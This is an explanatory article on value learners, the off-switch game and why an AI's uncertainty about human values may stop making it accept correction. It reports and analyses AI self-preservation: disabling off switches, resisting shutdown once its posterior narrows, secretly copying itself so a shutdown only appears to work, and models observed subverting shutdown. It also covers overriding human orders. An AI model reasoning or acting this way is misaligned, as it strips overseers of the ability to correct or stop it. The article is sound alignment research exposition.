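# Methods for preventing a value learner's uncertainty from collapsing

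## Why would an AI that is unsure of human values accept correction?

A value learner is an artificial intelligence that aims to satisfy human preferences it does not fully know, and infers them from evidence such as what people choose, what they say and what they stop. Researchers proposed the idea because engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective, and people are poor at writing down what they want. A machine with a slightly wrong objective has a reason to resist being switched off, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, because it can't achieve anything while it is off. A value learner should behave differently because it may be mistaken about what people want. An order to stop is evidence about its own goal, so complying can be the best way to pursue that goal.

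Deference means letting a human decision, such as an order to stop, override the AI's own best guess. A value learner's deference depends on its uncertainty about human values, which shrinks as it learns. The proposals for preserving some of that uncertainty all build on, or react to, one argument about why an unsure AI would defer.

In tests by Schlatter and colleagues, leading language models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task (cited in Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*).

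### Value learning and assistance games

A reward function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In ordinary AI design, the engineer supplies this function and the machine maximises it. Stuart Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls this the standard model and proposes three principles to replace it. First, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as it can. Second, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Third, everything it learns about them ultimately comes from human behaviour.

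Probability theory makes the second and third principles precise. The learner starts with a hypothesis space, which is the set of possible human preferences it can represent, and a prior, which is the probability it gives each one before seeing any evidence. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the prior into a posterior based on what it observes. Suppose a household robot assigns a 50% probability to its owner wanting her old newspapers kept and 50% to her wanting them thrown away. It then sees her take one back off the recycling pile, which she is four times as likely to do if she wants them kept. The posterior probability that she wants them kept is 80%.

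Uncertainty about the reward makes an AI behave differently from a confident one only if the AI might get more evidence about that reward. As Russell points out, an AI that can learn nothing more will act exactly as it would if it replaced its hypotheses with their average.

The standard formal setting is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined under the name in its title. A human and a robot act in the same world over a series of steps. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, their actions and a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a prior over it. The robot does not adopt the human's wants as its own. For example, a robot that watches its owner in the morning should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want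 coffee for itself.

Sharing a reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the same paper, a person and a robot make office supplies, where a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.52, the person prefers paperclips very slightly, and working alone she would make two, worth 1.04. A robot that interprets this as a clear preference for paperclips will make 90 of them, worth 46.8, although 50 of each would be worth 50. By making one of each instead, the person gives up 0.04 but can show the robot that she is nearly indifferent.

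Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best joint behaviour can depend only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ, rather than on the whole history. So if an optimal robot defers in one case and overrides in another that looks the same from outside, its posterior differs between the two cases.

### The off-switch game

The case of shutdown needs only a very small assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the AI one possible action, worth some amount U to the human. U may be positive or negative. The human knows it and the AI has only a belief about it. The AI moves first and has three options:

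- It can act at once, bypassing the human, who receives U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

The AI's objective is to do whatever is best for the human. Its incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better of its other two moves. When Δ is positive, the AI does not disable its off switch.

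Suppose first that the human is perfectly rational, and so permits the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then gives the AI the good outcomes and spares it the bad ones. If it had acted at once it would have taken both. If it had switched itself off it would have had neither. The human's veto is therefore free information about the sign of U, and free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Theorem 1 of the paper puts a figure on the gain:

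Δ = the smaller of [Pr(U > 0) × average benefit when U > 0] and [Pr(U < 0) × average harm when U < 0]

If the AI would otherwise act, its expected gain from waiting for the human's decision is the harm that a veto would prevent. If it would otherwise shut down, the gain is the benefit it would have lost. With a rational human, this gain is never negative, so the AI has no reason to disable the switch. If the AI gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, the gain is positive and waiting is strictly the best choice.

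The result holds even when the AI is highly confident. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that an action is worth +10, with a 1% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 9.8 on average and waiting is worth 9.9, so the AI still waits, but by a margin of only 0.1.

The argument works because the human's choice depends on U. If she were replaced by a coin that permits the action with probability p, waiting would be worth p times the average of U, which is never more than the better of acting and shutting down. An AI therefore has no reason to leave itself open to a random failure such as a lightning strike, but it does have a reason to let a person switch it off if her decision to do so is correlated with its being wrong.

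An AI that is certain of U has no incentive to defer, even to a perfectly rational human. It already knows what she will decide, so Δ falls to zero and it is indifferent between waiting for her and taking the right action at once. If there is any chance that she will choose wrongly, Δ is negative. Benavoli and colleagues show that a small penalty for each message between human and machine removes this indifference, and an AI with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a flawless human.

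### A human who makes mistakes

No real overseer is flawless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler, riding alone, to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler understands almost nothing about driving, so a large red off switch within her reach would be a hazard.

To handle cases between the toddler and the perfect judge they give the human a noise level, β. She permits an action worth U with probability

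1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

At β = 0 she is perfectly rational. As β grows her choices approach a coin toss. In between she errs mostly where little is at stake: with β = 1 she permits an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 5 more than 99% of the time. If the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Theorem 2 holds:

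Δ = σ² × (average sensitivity of the human's choice to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the AI)

Sensitivity is the slope of the curve above, or how much the probability of permission rises with a small increase in value. Overruling means going against what the AI would have done on its best guess. If the AI favours acting, that means pressing the switch. To derive the formula, we use the fact that for a normally distributed U, the average of U times any smooth function of U equals μ times the average of the function, plus σ² times the average of its slope. Applying this to the probability of permission gives the value of waiting. Subtracting μ if μ is positive, or 0 if it is negative, then gives the formula.

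The first term is what the AI gains because interruptions do not come at random, and it grows with the square of the AI's uncertainty. The second term is what the AI would expect to lose if they did. The table gives the results for μ = 1, where the AI thinks the action is probably good and acting at once is always worth 1.

| Human | σ | Value of waiting | Δ | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
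| Rational (β = 0) | 2 | 1.40 | +0.40 | Waits |
| Rational (β = 0) | 0.5 | 1.004 | +0.004 | Waits, for almost nothing |
| Noisy (β = 1) | 2 | 1.21 | +0.21 | Waits |
| Noisy (β = 1) | 0.5 | 0.77 | −0.23 | Acts at once |

In the last two rows, the human, the AI's aim and its average estimate of the action's value are the same. Only the AI's confidence differs, and that is enough to determine whether it waits for its overseer or bypasses them. The change comes at a σ of about 1.4.

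The frequencies of error explain why. At σ = 2, the AI believes that the action is harmful with probability 31%, and it expects the human to veto it 35% of the time. Many of those vetoes will be correct, and the mistaken ones will fall mostly on actions that matter little. At σ = 0.5, the AI puts the probability of harm at about 2% but still expects a veto 28% of the time. It therefore believes that nearly every veto would be a mistake that leaves the human worse off, and that it serves her better by not asking. Whether it does depends on whether its belief about the action was sound, which the calculation of Δ does not test.

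An AI becomes less useful if its designer keeps its uncertainty, σ, larger than its evidence warrants.

The bell curve and the particular error formula are used only for convenience. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any belief about U and any pattern of human error. Its analysis needs five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each of those two cases. For an AI inclined to act, waiting is better when correct vetoes prevent more expected harm than mistaken vetoes destroy in expected benefit. As the AI grows more confident that the action is good, the expected harm prevented shrinks towards zero, but the expected benefit lost does not.

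In these models the AI's belief is given. Benavoli and colleagues had the AI learn it from a list of the human's stated preferences, and reached the same conclusion: with a human who makes mistakes, an AI that has no uncertainty never finds deferring optimal. They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences to learn from, and compared four ways of computing the posterior. One method kept only the most probable account of the human's preferences, much as an ordinary neural network would, and it never deferred. The other three kept some uncertainty and deferred in some of the runs, with little difference between the crude approximations and the accurate method. This matters in practice because engineers can rarely compute an exact posterior. The results also mean that a system can lack the incentive to defer from the start if its designers gave it no way to represent uncertainty.

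### Beyond a single round

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name two limits of their model. It covers only one decision, and the human's choice whether to switch the AI off is the AI's only source of information about U. They note that an AI with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself. This possibility led to the later objection known as fully updated deference, that an AI which has learned all it can, or expects to, has no further reason to defer. Work on the off-switch game has been slow to address the first limit. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which recasts the game as one in which the human sends the AI a message about her preferences, still leaves repeated interaction to future work.

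Until recently, assistance games were toy problems with perhaps ten possible goals on a small grid, because planning under uncertainty about the goal is computationally very hard. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the building game Minecraft in which an AI assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. A standard reinforcement learning method built almost nothing, because it mainly learned that placing blocks on a guess tends to lose points. The AssistanceZero method instead trains a neural network to predict both the goal and the human's next action, and uses those predictions to search ahead for good moves.

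With a simulated human partner, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3%. Real participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They were struck that when a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant went on to remove others that shared the mistake. A value learner should treat objections this way, as evidence about the goal. The result is weaker evidence about how an assistant would respond to an off switch, because the task never tested the assistant's confidence against an order to stop.

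Laidlaw and colleagues left the training of language models to future work. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the framework to such models without retraining them. The agent lists several things the user might mean, weighs them, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a household planning benchmark, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct the agent afterwards, it often acted before asking. That is sensible for a misread question but would be less so for an action that nobody can undo. Ordinary reasoning models, which were given no such method for deciding when to ask,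 requested fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. Over time, the human and assistant together earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists think are distinct are the same. The guarantee also requires the human to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which limits its relevance to ordinary users.

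When a person and an AI interact over several moves, whether she can correct it depends on how it interprets her actions, and an interpretation that looks reasonable can leave her unable to. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns to build one of two shapes out of blocks. The robot assumes, as most methods for inferring goals do, that the person acts as she would if she were working alone. At a certain point, the only sensible move towards the shape she wants is to place a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block either at the side or on top. A side block is therefore twice as likely under the right shape. If the robot begins 70% confident in the wrong shape, a side block raises its belief in the right one from 30% to 46%, which is still less than half, so it completes the wrong shape. If she places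 her block on top instead, the robot takes this as confirmation and also completes the wrong shape. Whenever the robot begins more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, nothing she can do in the game will stop it. A robot that instead assumes she picks her moves partly to inform it will treat the side block as a signal. Within the class of games the paper analyses, one such signal is enough to identify the goal, whatever the robot believed at the start.

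## Why does a value learner's uncertainty run out?

A value learner that waits for a fallible human at first may later bypass her, because evidence about what people want narrows its posterior.

### How evidence narrows a posterior

Suppose the AI's prior for U, the value of its proposed action, is a bell curve with standard deviation σ₀. Each piece of evidence, such as a remark about how a similar action turned out, equals U plus a random error with variance r. After n independent observations the posterior is again a bell curve, with variance

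1 / (1/σ₀² + n/r)

The precision of a belief is the reciprocal of its variance. The prior has precision 1/σ₀² and each observation adds 1/r, so precision can only rise. Suppose σ₀ = 2 and r = 16. Each observation is then weak, with a typical error of 4, twice the spread of the prior, and the variance after n observations is 16/(4 + n). Suppose the AI's average estimate of U stays at 1 and the human's noise level is β = 1, as in the earlier table. The AI waits for her at the start and still waits after three observations, when σ is 1.51. After five, σ is 1.33, just below the threshold for waiting, and the AI acts without her. After 60, σ is 0.5, as in the table's last row.

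The formula depends on the number of observations but not on their values. Sixty remarks that agree closely leave the AI as confident as sixty that vary widely, because it treats r as known and attributes any variation to noise. In other models, a surprising observation can temporarily widen the posterior. But the learner can never expect an observation to increase its uncertainty, because its average posterior variance equals its prior variance minus the variance of the shift the observation will cause in its estimate.

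Uncertainty can shrink very quickly when the learner has only a few hypotheses. If the household robot from the previous section sees its owner take back five newspapers, and treats each case as independent evidence, its odds that she wants them kept rise from 1:1 to 1,024:1.

### What the consistency theorems promise

Narrowing would do little harm if beliefs always narrowed onto the truth. Statisticians call a posterior consistent if, given enough data, it puts almost all its probability within any chosen distance of the truth. Joseph Doob proved the classic guarantee in 1949, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. Roughly, if the truth is drawn from the learner's own prior and every hypothesis predicts a different pattern of observations, then with probability 1 the posterior concentrates around the truth as independent observations accumulate.

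When consistency holds, the prior also loses its influence. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows that two learners who start from different priors and see the same data end up with nearly the same beliefs.

Different preferences can produce identical behaviour, and a value learner can't tell such preferences apart however long it watches. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* illustrates this with a cook whose liking for a risotto depends on how much butter is in it. After 30 of her comparisons, the learner's average estimate ranks the amounts of butter as she does. But the learner can never recover how much she enjoys each amount, because any change to those values that kept their order would produce the same comparisons.

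The prior must also not rule out the truth. Doob's theorem covers only a set of possible truths to which the prior gives probability 1, so a prior that puts all its probability on a single value satisfies the theorem, yet a learner with that prior learns nothing. Miller replies to this standard criticism that a well-chosen prior over a finite number of parameters leaves only a negligible set of exceptions, although nobody can say whether a particular value belongs to it. With infinitely many parameters, the set of exceptions can be very large. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, found failures even with fairly natural priors.

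Finally, the theorem assumes that the learner's actions don't affect the evidence it receives, but a value learner's actions do. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, analyse an advertiser that uses its own results to estimate how much it would sell without advertising and how much each extra unit of spending adds. Each period it spends what its current estimates recommend. As the estimates settle, its spending becomes nearly constant, so it can't tell whether the adverts caused the sales. Under mild conditions, the estimate of the adverts' effect settles on a wrong figure with probability 1 for almost every true value, even though the advertiser's model is correct and it applies Bayes' rule without error. The advertiser never becomes certain of the wrong figure, but it stops learning. Kaji and colleagues apply the result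 to AI agents that handle a recurring decision and maximise each period's payoff. Similarly, an assistant that avoids whatever its owner might dislike could stop learning whether she does dislike those things.

### Obedience falls as the learner improves

Even a learner that does learn the true reward obeys less over time. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns from orders. At each step the human orders one of several actions, and the robot then decides which to take. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights, θ. She orders an action with probability proportional to exp(value/β), which extends the off-switch game's model of human error to many options. The robot estimates θ from all her orders so far and takes the action that is best on that estimate. Each step brings a new set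 of actions, so the robot never has to give up reward now to learn something for later.

A robot that acts on the average of its posterior does at least as well, in expectation, as one that always obeys. The two behave identically if the human is perfectly rational, because she always orders the best action. If she makes mistakes, the first robot does better by sometimes disobeying her.

Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot carries out the human's current order. They prove (Theorem 2) that if the robot's estimate of θ converges to the truth, its obedience converges to the probability that the order is optimal. This is because a robot that knows θ always takes the best action, so it follows an order only when the human has ordered that action. Suppose the human's rationality parameter β is 1 and she chooses between two actions whose values differ by 1. She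 orders the better one about 73% of the time, so in the long run the robot obeys about 73% of her orders and overrides the other 27%.

The paper's 2017 simulation used 10 actions, 10 features and a β of 2. The robot estimated θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that made the orders so far most probable. Such a robot follows the human's first order as long as some possible θ could justify it. Obedience then fell as orders accumulated, until the robot followed only optimal orders. Meanwhile, its reward rose above that of a blindly obedient robot. With a more erratic human, the robot learned more slowly but eventually gained more by ignoring her.

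Milli and colleagues present the loss of obedience as a trade-off for better service, and in their model it is, because the robot overrides only mistaken orders and the human is better off. The orders in the model are suggestions, and there is no switch to disable, so the result applies to a robot that stops taking advice, not to one that resists shutdown. The loss of obedience is also harmless only if the robot's estimate is converging on the human's true preferences. Milli and colleagues warn that with a wrong model of those preferences, the advantage of autonomy "can easily become the rebellion regret", and their simulations of robots that track too few features support this.

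### Settling on a wrong answer

A value learner's hypothesis space is its designers' guess at what people might want, and it will probably leave something out. Bayes' rule still spreads all the probability over the hypotheses they included. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that fit the data best, even if they fit it badly.

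Statisticians measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average of log(p/q) over observations drawn from the true distribution, where p is an observation's probability under that distribution and q is its probability under the hypothesis. A smaller divergence means a better fit. The odds in favor of the better-fitting of two hypotheses grow exponentially with the number of observations, at a rate equal to the difference between their divergences, so even a small difference in fit eventually produces near-certainty.

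Suppose the household robot considers only two possibilities. It expects the owner to take back 90% of the newspapers it discards if she wants them all kept, and 10% if she wants them all gone. She actually wants the ones with an unfinished crossword, which are 60% of them. Each paper she takes back multiplies the odds in favour of "keep them all" by nine, and each one she leaves divides the odds by nine. If the odds start even, they are 81 to 1 after ten papers, with six taken and four left. After 50 papers, with 30 taken and 20 left, they are about 3.5 billion to 1. The robot is almost certain of "keep them all", even though that hypothesis predicted she would leave only five of the 50, because its only other hypothesis fits her choices even worse.

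The divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts a person's behaviour, which may differ from how well acting on it would serve her. A hypothesis can predict nearly everything she does and still be badly wrong about the outcome she cares about most, if that outcome rarely occurs.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters and calculated how quickly the posterior settles. On a rough reading of their conditions, it approaches the nearest wrong answer about as fast as it would have approached a right one, so you can't tell that a model is wrong from how quickly the learner becomes confident. Some errors in a model are harmless, however. In one of their examples, a learner assumes the wrong noise distribution and still finds the correct relationship in the data.

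Berk showed that several hypotheses can tie for the best fit, in which case the posterior may never settle on one of them. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, finds that with a continuous range of hypotheses, Bayes' rule favours explanations that require fewer exact coincidences. In his example, a worker can explain her stalled career by having no ability, or by having ability that bad circumstances exactly cancel. Both explanations fit her data equally well, but she comes to believe that she has no ability, because the other explanation requires two quantities to match precisely. Jin also shows that an arbitrarily small error in the model can change which explanation the posterior favours.

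If the learner's actions shape its evidence, they also help determine which wrong model it settles on. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that the posterior then concentrates on the models that best fit the results of the learner's most frequent actions.

A learner's deference depends on how confident it is, whether or not that confidence is justified. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* notes that its result about an AI without uncertainty depends only on the posterior having shrunk to a point, which may be the wrong one. Many deployed systems lack uncertainty from the start. Developers commonly train language models with a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to score answers. *RewardUQ* (2026) observes that standard reward models produce a single score with no measure of how uncertain it is.

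### A sign error that no order can correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017; CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) gives a small example of an AI that learns about human preferences using a faulty model. The AI chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the AI which option to take.

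With probability 0.9 the programmers have written the reward function correctly. With probability 0.1 they have made a sign error, and the AI calculates the risky option as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both figures beat 1, so the faulty AI takes the risky option whatever it believes about θ and whatever she orders. When θ is 1, she loses 50. The contribution to the expected value of the game is

0.1 × 0.5 × (−50) = −2.5

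No order can prevent this loss. Even if every other case yielded the maximum of 2, the total would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so she would do better not to switch the AI on.

Her orders don't even change the faulty AI's beliefs about θ. Its reward function implies that a sensible person would order the risky option whether θ was 0 or 1. When she orders the safe one, the AI treats this as one of her rare mistakes. Because that mistake is equally likely under either value, its posterior for θ stays at 50–50.

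Carey then adds a shutdown button that the human can press after the AI has started the risky option. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty AI expects 2 or 54 from continuing, so it ignores the button. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can order the safe option every time and shut down any AI that disobeys the order. This earns 1 from a correct AI and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the AI has a way to avoid the button, the faulty version takes it, and the expected result is again a loss of 2.5.

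Rewarding the AI for accepting shutdown doesn't reliably help. If the reward is 100, even the correct AI heads for the button, and the game's value is zero. The programmers could instead set the reward to exactly what the AI would have expected from continuing, but tiny differences would then determine its behaviour. It would avoid the button if the detour gained it 0.01, and stay within reach if the detour lost it 0.01.

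The deference theorems don't cover this AI, because they assume that it has the correct posterior and evaluates outcomes as the human does. A designer could have the AI give some probability to a sign error in its own code, but Carey argues that the designer would have to do the same for every possible fault. That would require an AI "uncertain about all things that could possibly matter", and he argues that no computer can carry out that calculation. He concludes that engineers need a shutdown mechanism that is small enough to verify separately and works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

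The example proves that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are. Its result also depends on the numbers chosen. If the harm were 10 instead of 50, the same sign error would subtract only 0.5 and the game would be worth playing.

### Three beliefs behind the same refusal

*The Veto Variable* (2026), an analysis of human override, says that an agent has reason to avoid a veto when it models human intervention as interference with no corrective value. A person who orders an AI to stop, and sees it carry on, may be facing any of three states of belief:

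- **The AI has settled on the truth.** It knows what she wants, and her order was a mistake. The robot that Milli and colleagues describe reaches this state in the long run, and by overriding her it leaves her better off.
- **The AI has settled on an error.** The household robot is billions to one in favour of keeping every newspaper. It calculates that overriding her is best, just as it would if it were right.
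- **The AI is still unsure, but nothing she says would change what it does.** Carey's faulty AI is evenly split over θ and takes the risky option regardless. In the Gaussian example, after five observations, the AI still gives a 23% probability that its action is harmful, but it expects her to veto too many good actions to be worth asking.

Engineers who can read the AI's posterior can see how narrow it is, but not whether it has settled on the truth, because the AI is equally confident either way. Its record of predictions may help. For example, the 20 newspapers left on the pile should make them suspicious of the household robot. Milli and colleagues propose a test of this kind for detecting a wrong model, but Carey describes a learner that would pass a check on its predictions. In his example, a person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, and the AI's model treats the two as the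 same action. The AI predicts her choice correctly every time. When the AI has to act, it performs the worse action, and if the better one was shutting down, it never shuts down.

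## Can deference end before the learner is certain?

A value learner can stop deferring while it is still very unsure what people want, if it expects that it could find out without leaving them in control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised this objection to the idea that uncertainty about values makes an AI accept correction. The article *Problem of fully updated deference* on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, explains the objection in detail.

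The off-switch game leaves out the possibility that deference ends before the AI is certain, because the human's veto is the AI's only source of information. An AI that can also watch people, question them or read what they have written can learn from those sources without accepting the veto.

### From three possible goals to a refusal

Arbital describes an AI with three candidate goals, each with probability one third. No single outcome is close to the best possible under all three. The AI also believes that people tend to act on the right goal, so leaving them to themselves would lead to a result that scores fairly well on whichever goal is correct.

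The AI starts to pursue the first goal and sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It infers that the first goal was wrong, which leaves two equally likely goals. It can then pursue one of them, pursue a compromise, or shut down and leave the world to people. Shutting down is the better choice if the outcome people would achieve, averaged over the remaining goals, scores higher than the AI's best compromise. This can be true even if people are much less capable than the AI, because they are pursuing one goal while the AI is hedging between two.

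The AI has reason to defer only if hedging between its remaining goals works poorly. According to Arbital, if the two remaining goals were paperclips and staples, filling half the universe with each would probably beat anything people would do. The case for deference improves as the goals become more numerous and less alike. Scott Alexander (2022) explains in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* that with two goals left, human aims must match the AI's true target at least halfway, whereas with a million possibilities a very faint match would be enough.

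The argument so far favours deference, but the AI could instead avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. The illustrative scores below assume that all three goals are equally likely, as they were at the start. A score of 1 is the best the AI could do if it knew the goal.

| Plan | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Bet on one goal | 0.33 |
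| Pursue the best compromise | 0.40 |
| Shut down and leave matters to people | 0.70 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn the goal, then pursue it | 0.95 |

A bet scores 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. People score 0.70 because they know the goal but are less able to achieve it. The last plan loses 0.05 because of the time spent learning and the occasional misreading.

Without the last plan, the incentive to defer, Δ, is 0.70 − 0.40 = +0.30. With it, Δ is 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25. The AI's uncertainty and the people's reliability are the same in both cases. Deferring has the higher expected value only while the AI has no way to learn first and act afterwards.

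The AI doesn't need to expect certainty either. Suppose its studies would let it pick the right goal only 75% of the time, and a wrong pick is worth nothing. Acting alone would then be worth 0.75, which is still more than 0.70.

### Learning is not the same as deferring

The off-switch argument relies on the principle that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for anyone who maximises expected value and is sure to update by Bayes' rule. But *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that deferring differs from learning, because an AI that defers gains information but also gives up the option of acting against what it hears.

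Neth illustrates the difference with an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman named Alice. The assistant thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure she would want the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking her and obeying is worth 40.5 if her answer is perfectly reliable. If there is a 2% chance that she gives a wrong answer about what she wants, because she misspeaks, deceives herself or has some strategic reason to mislead, asking and obeying is worth about 39.7. Asking and then deciding freely is worth 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said. In this example, the assistant stops deferring once the chance of a misleading answer passes about 1.2%.

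Good's theorem therefore supports learning first and acting afterwards at least as well as it supports deference. If watching people has no downside, an AI that watches before choosing whether to act or defer can't expect to do worse, by its own standards, than one that defers now.

The theorem has exceptions, and Neth discusses two that might apply to advanced AI. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case will sometimes refuse free information because the evidence might mislead it. An agent that assigns some probability to updating incorrectly, which seems sensible for any physical machine, will sometimes refuse it too. Either kind of AI might be less inclined to study people before acting, but it would also have less reason to ask them, so Neth treats these exceptions as further ways for deference to fail.

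### Why the AI would resist now

Even if an AI would stop deferring only after years of study, people might not have that time to correct it. An AI that can foresee what it will learn has a reason to protect itself now, because if it is shut down, it never reaches the outcome worth 0.95. Arbital argues that if programmers can predict that an AI will eventually want to act without interference, a sufficiently capable AI can predict this too. A consistent Bayesian can't expect its beliefs to shift in a known direction, because it would already have shifted them. The AI should therefore treat shutdown today much as it would after seeing all the evidence. Arbital suggests that even reasoning below the human level might be enough for this.

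Resistance might fail, however. Suppose a failed attempt damages trust and property so badly that the result is worth only 0.20. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, resisting is worth

0.95p + 0.20(1 − p)

This exceeds 0.70 when p is above two thirds. Two AIs with identical goals and uncertainty can therefore behave differently, because only the one with a good chance of success resists. A long record of compliance in weaker systems would be weak evidence of what stronger ones would do. Resistance could also be hard to detect. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI secretly copies itself and lets people shut down the original hardware, so the shutdown appears to have worked.

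### Why unresolvable uncertainty gives no protection

Arbital considers and rejects the idea of making the goal unlearnable so that the AI stays uncertain forever. A designer might try this if the problem is that the AI expects to learn the right goal.

Deferring to people is better than acting on a compromise between possible goals only if people behave differently depending on which goal is right. But the AI can then learn the goal by observing their behaviour. A designer who prevents this by making human behaviour uninformative also removes the reason to leave the decision to people.

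The mathematics is short. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the three goals, and let U₁(a), U₂(a) and U₃(a) be the scores of a plan a under each. The plan's expected value is

p₁U₁(a) + p₂U₂(a) + p₃U₃(a)

If no observation can change the probabilities, they are constants, and the whole expression is a fixed function of the plan. The AI then ranks all its plans, including disabling its off switch, exactly as it would if its programmers had given it that function as its only goal. Its uncertainty affects which compromise it pursues but gives it no reason to consult anyone.

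In the example, the score of 0.70 for leaving matters to people assumed that they act on the right goal. If their goal is unrelated to the right one, they achieve 0.70 on a goal that is correct only a third of the time, so leaving matters to them scores about 0.23. The AI prefers its own compromise, which scores 0.40, and so it resists shutdown as firmly as a machine with a fixed objective, even though it is as uncertain as it was at the start.

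An uncertain AI is cautious because it expects to learn more. michaelcohen (2023), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, proposes measuring this expectation directly. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is high when an AI spreads its probability over many goals. Expected information gain is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the AI's beliefs some steps from now and its beliefs today, or roughly how much it expects to change its mind. An AI can have high entropy and no expected information gain. michaelcohen also warns that an AI's expected information gain tends towards zero as it acts and learns. The advertiser in the previous section had reached a similar state when it stopped learning without becoming certain.

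Uncertainty can also stop mattering when the AI could in principle resolve it. In the exchange that Alexander published, Yudkowsky says that an AI stops investigating when the expected benefit of more information is smaller than the loss from gathering it. If another month of questions would raise the expected score by 0.01 and the delay would lower it by 0.02, the AI acts on its current average, even if its posterior is still broad.

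### When the AI learns the wrong lesson

Whether this is dangerous depends on what the AI will want once it has learned all it can. Arbital calls this final goal T and treats it as already implied by the AI's prior and its rules for interpreting evidence. The AI averages over any remaining uncertainty, so T behaves like a fixed goal. If T differs greatly from what people value, the AI has the same reasons to resist them as if its programmers had programmed T directly.

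Alexander gives a deliberately absurd example in which programmers try to build an AI that serves human preferences, but end up with one whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure what that colour is. The programmers could argue that it should let them shut it down, because people left to themselves would at least get the colour right. But the AI can do better by asking people for their favourite colour and then making the paperclips. It is truly uncertain, and people have information it needs, but that information is unrelated to the flaw in its goal.

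An order to stop may be strong evidence that the AI has made a mistake. The AI will treat it as evidence, but only by moving probability among the goals it already considers, and it will then trust the result. To defer, it would have to believe that its conclusions would still be worse than people's even after it had taken their alarm into account. According to Arbital, there is no known simple way to give an AI that belief, although some researchers have tried to build lasting self-doubt into the learning process.

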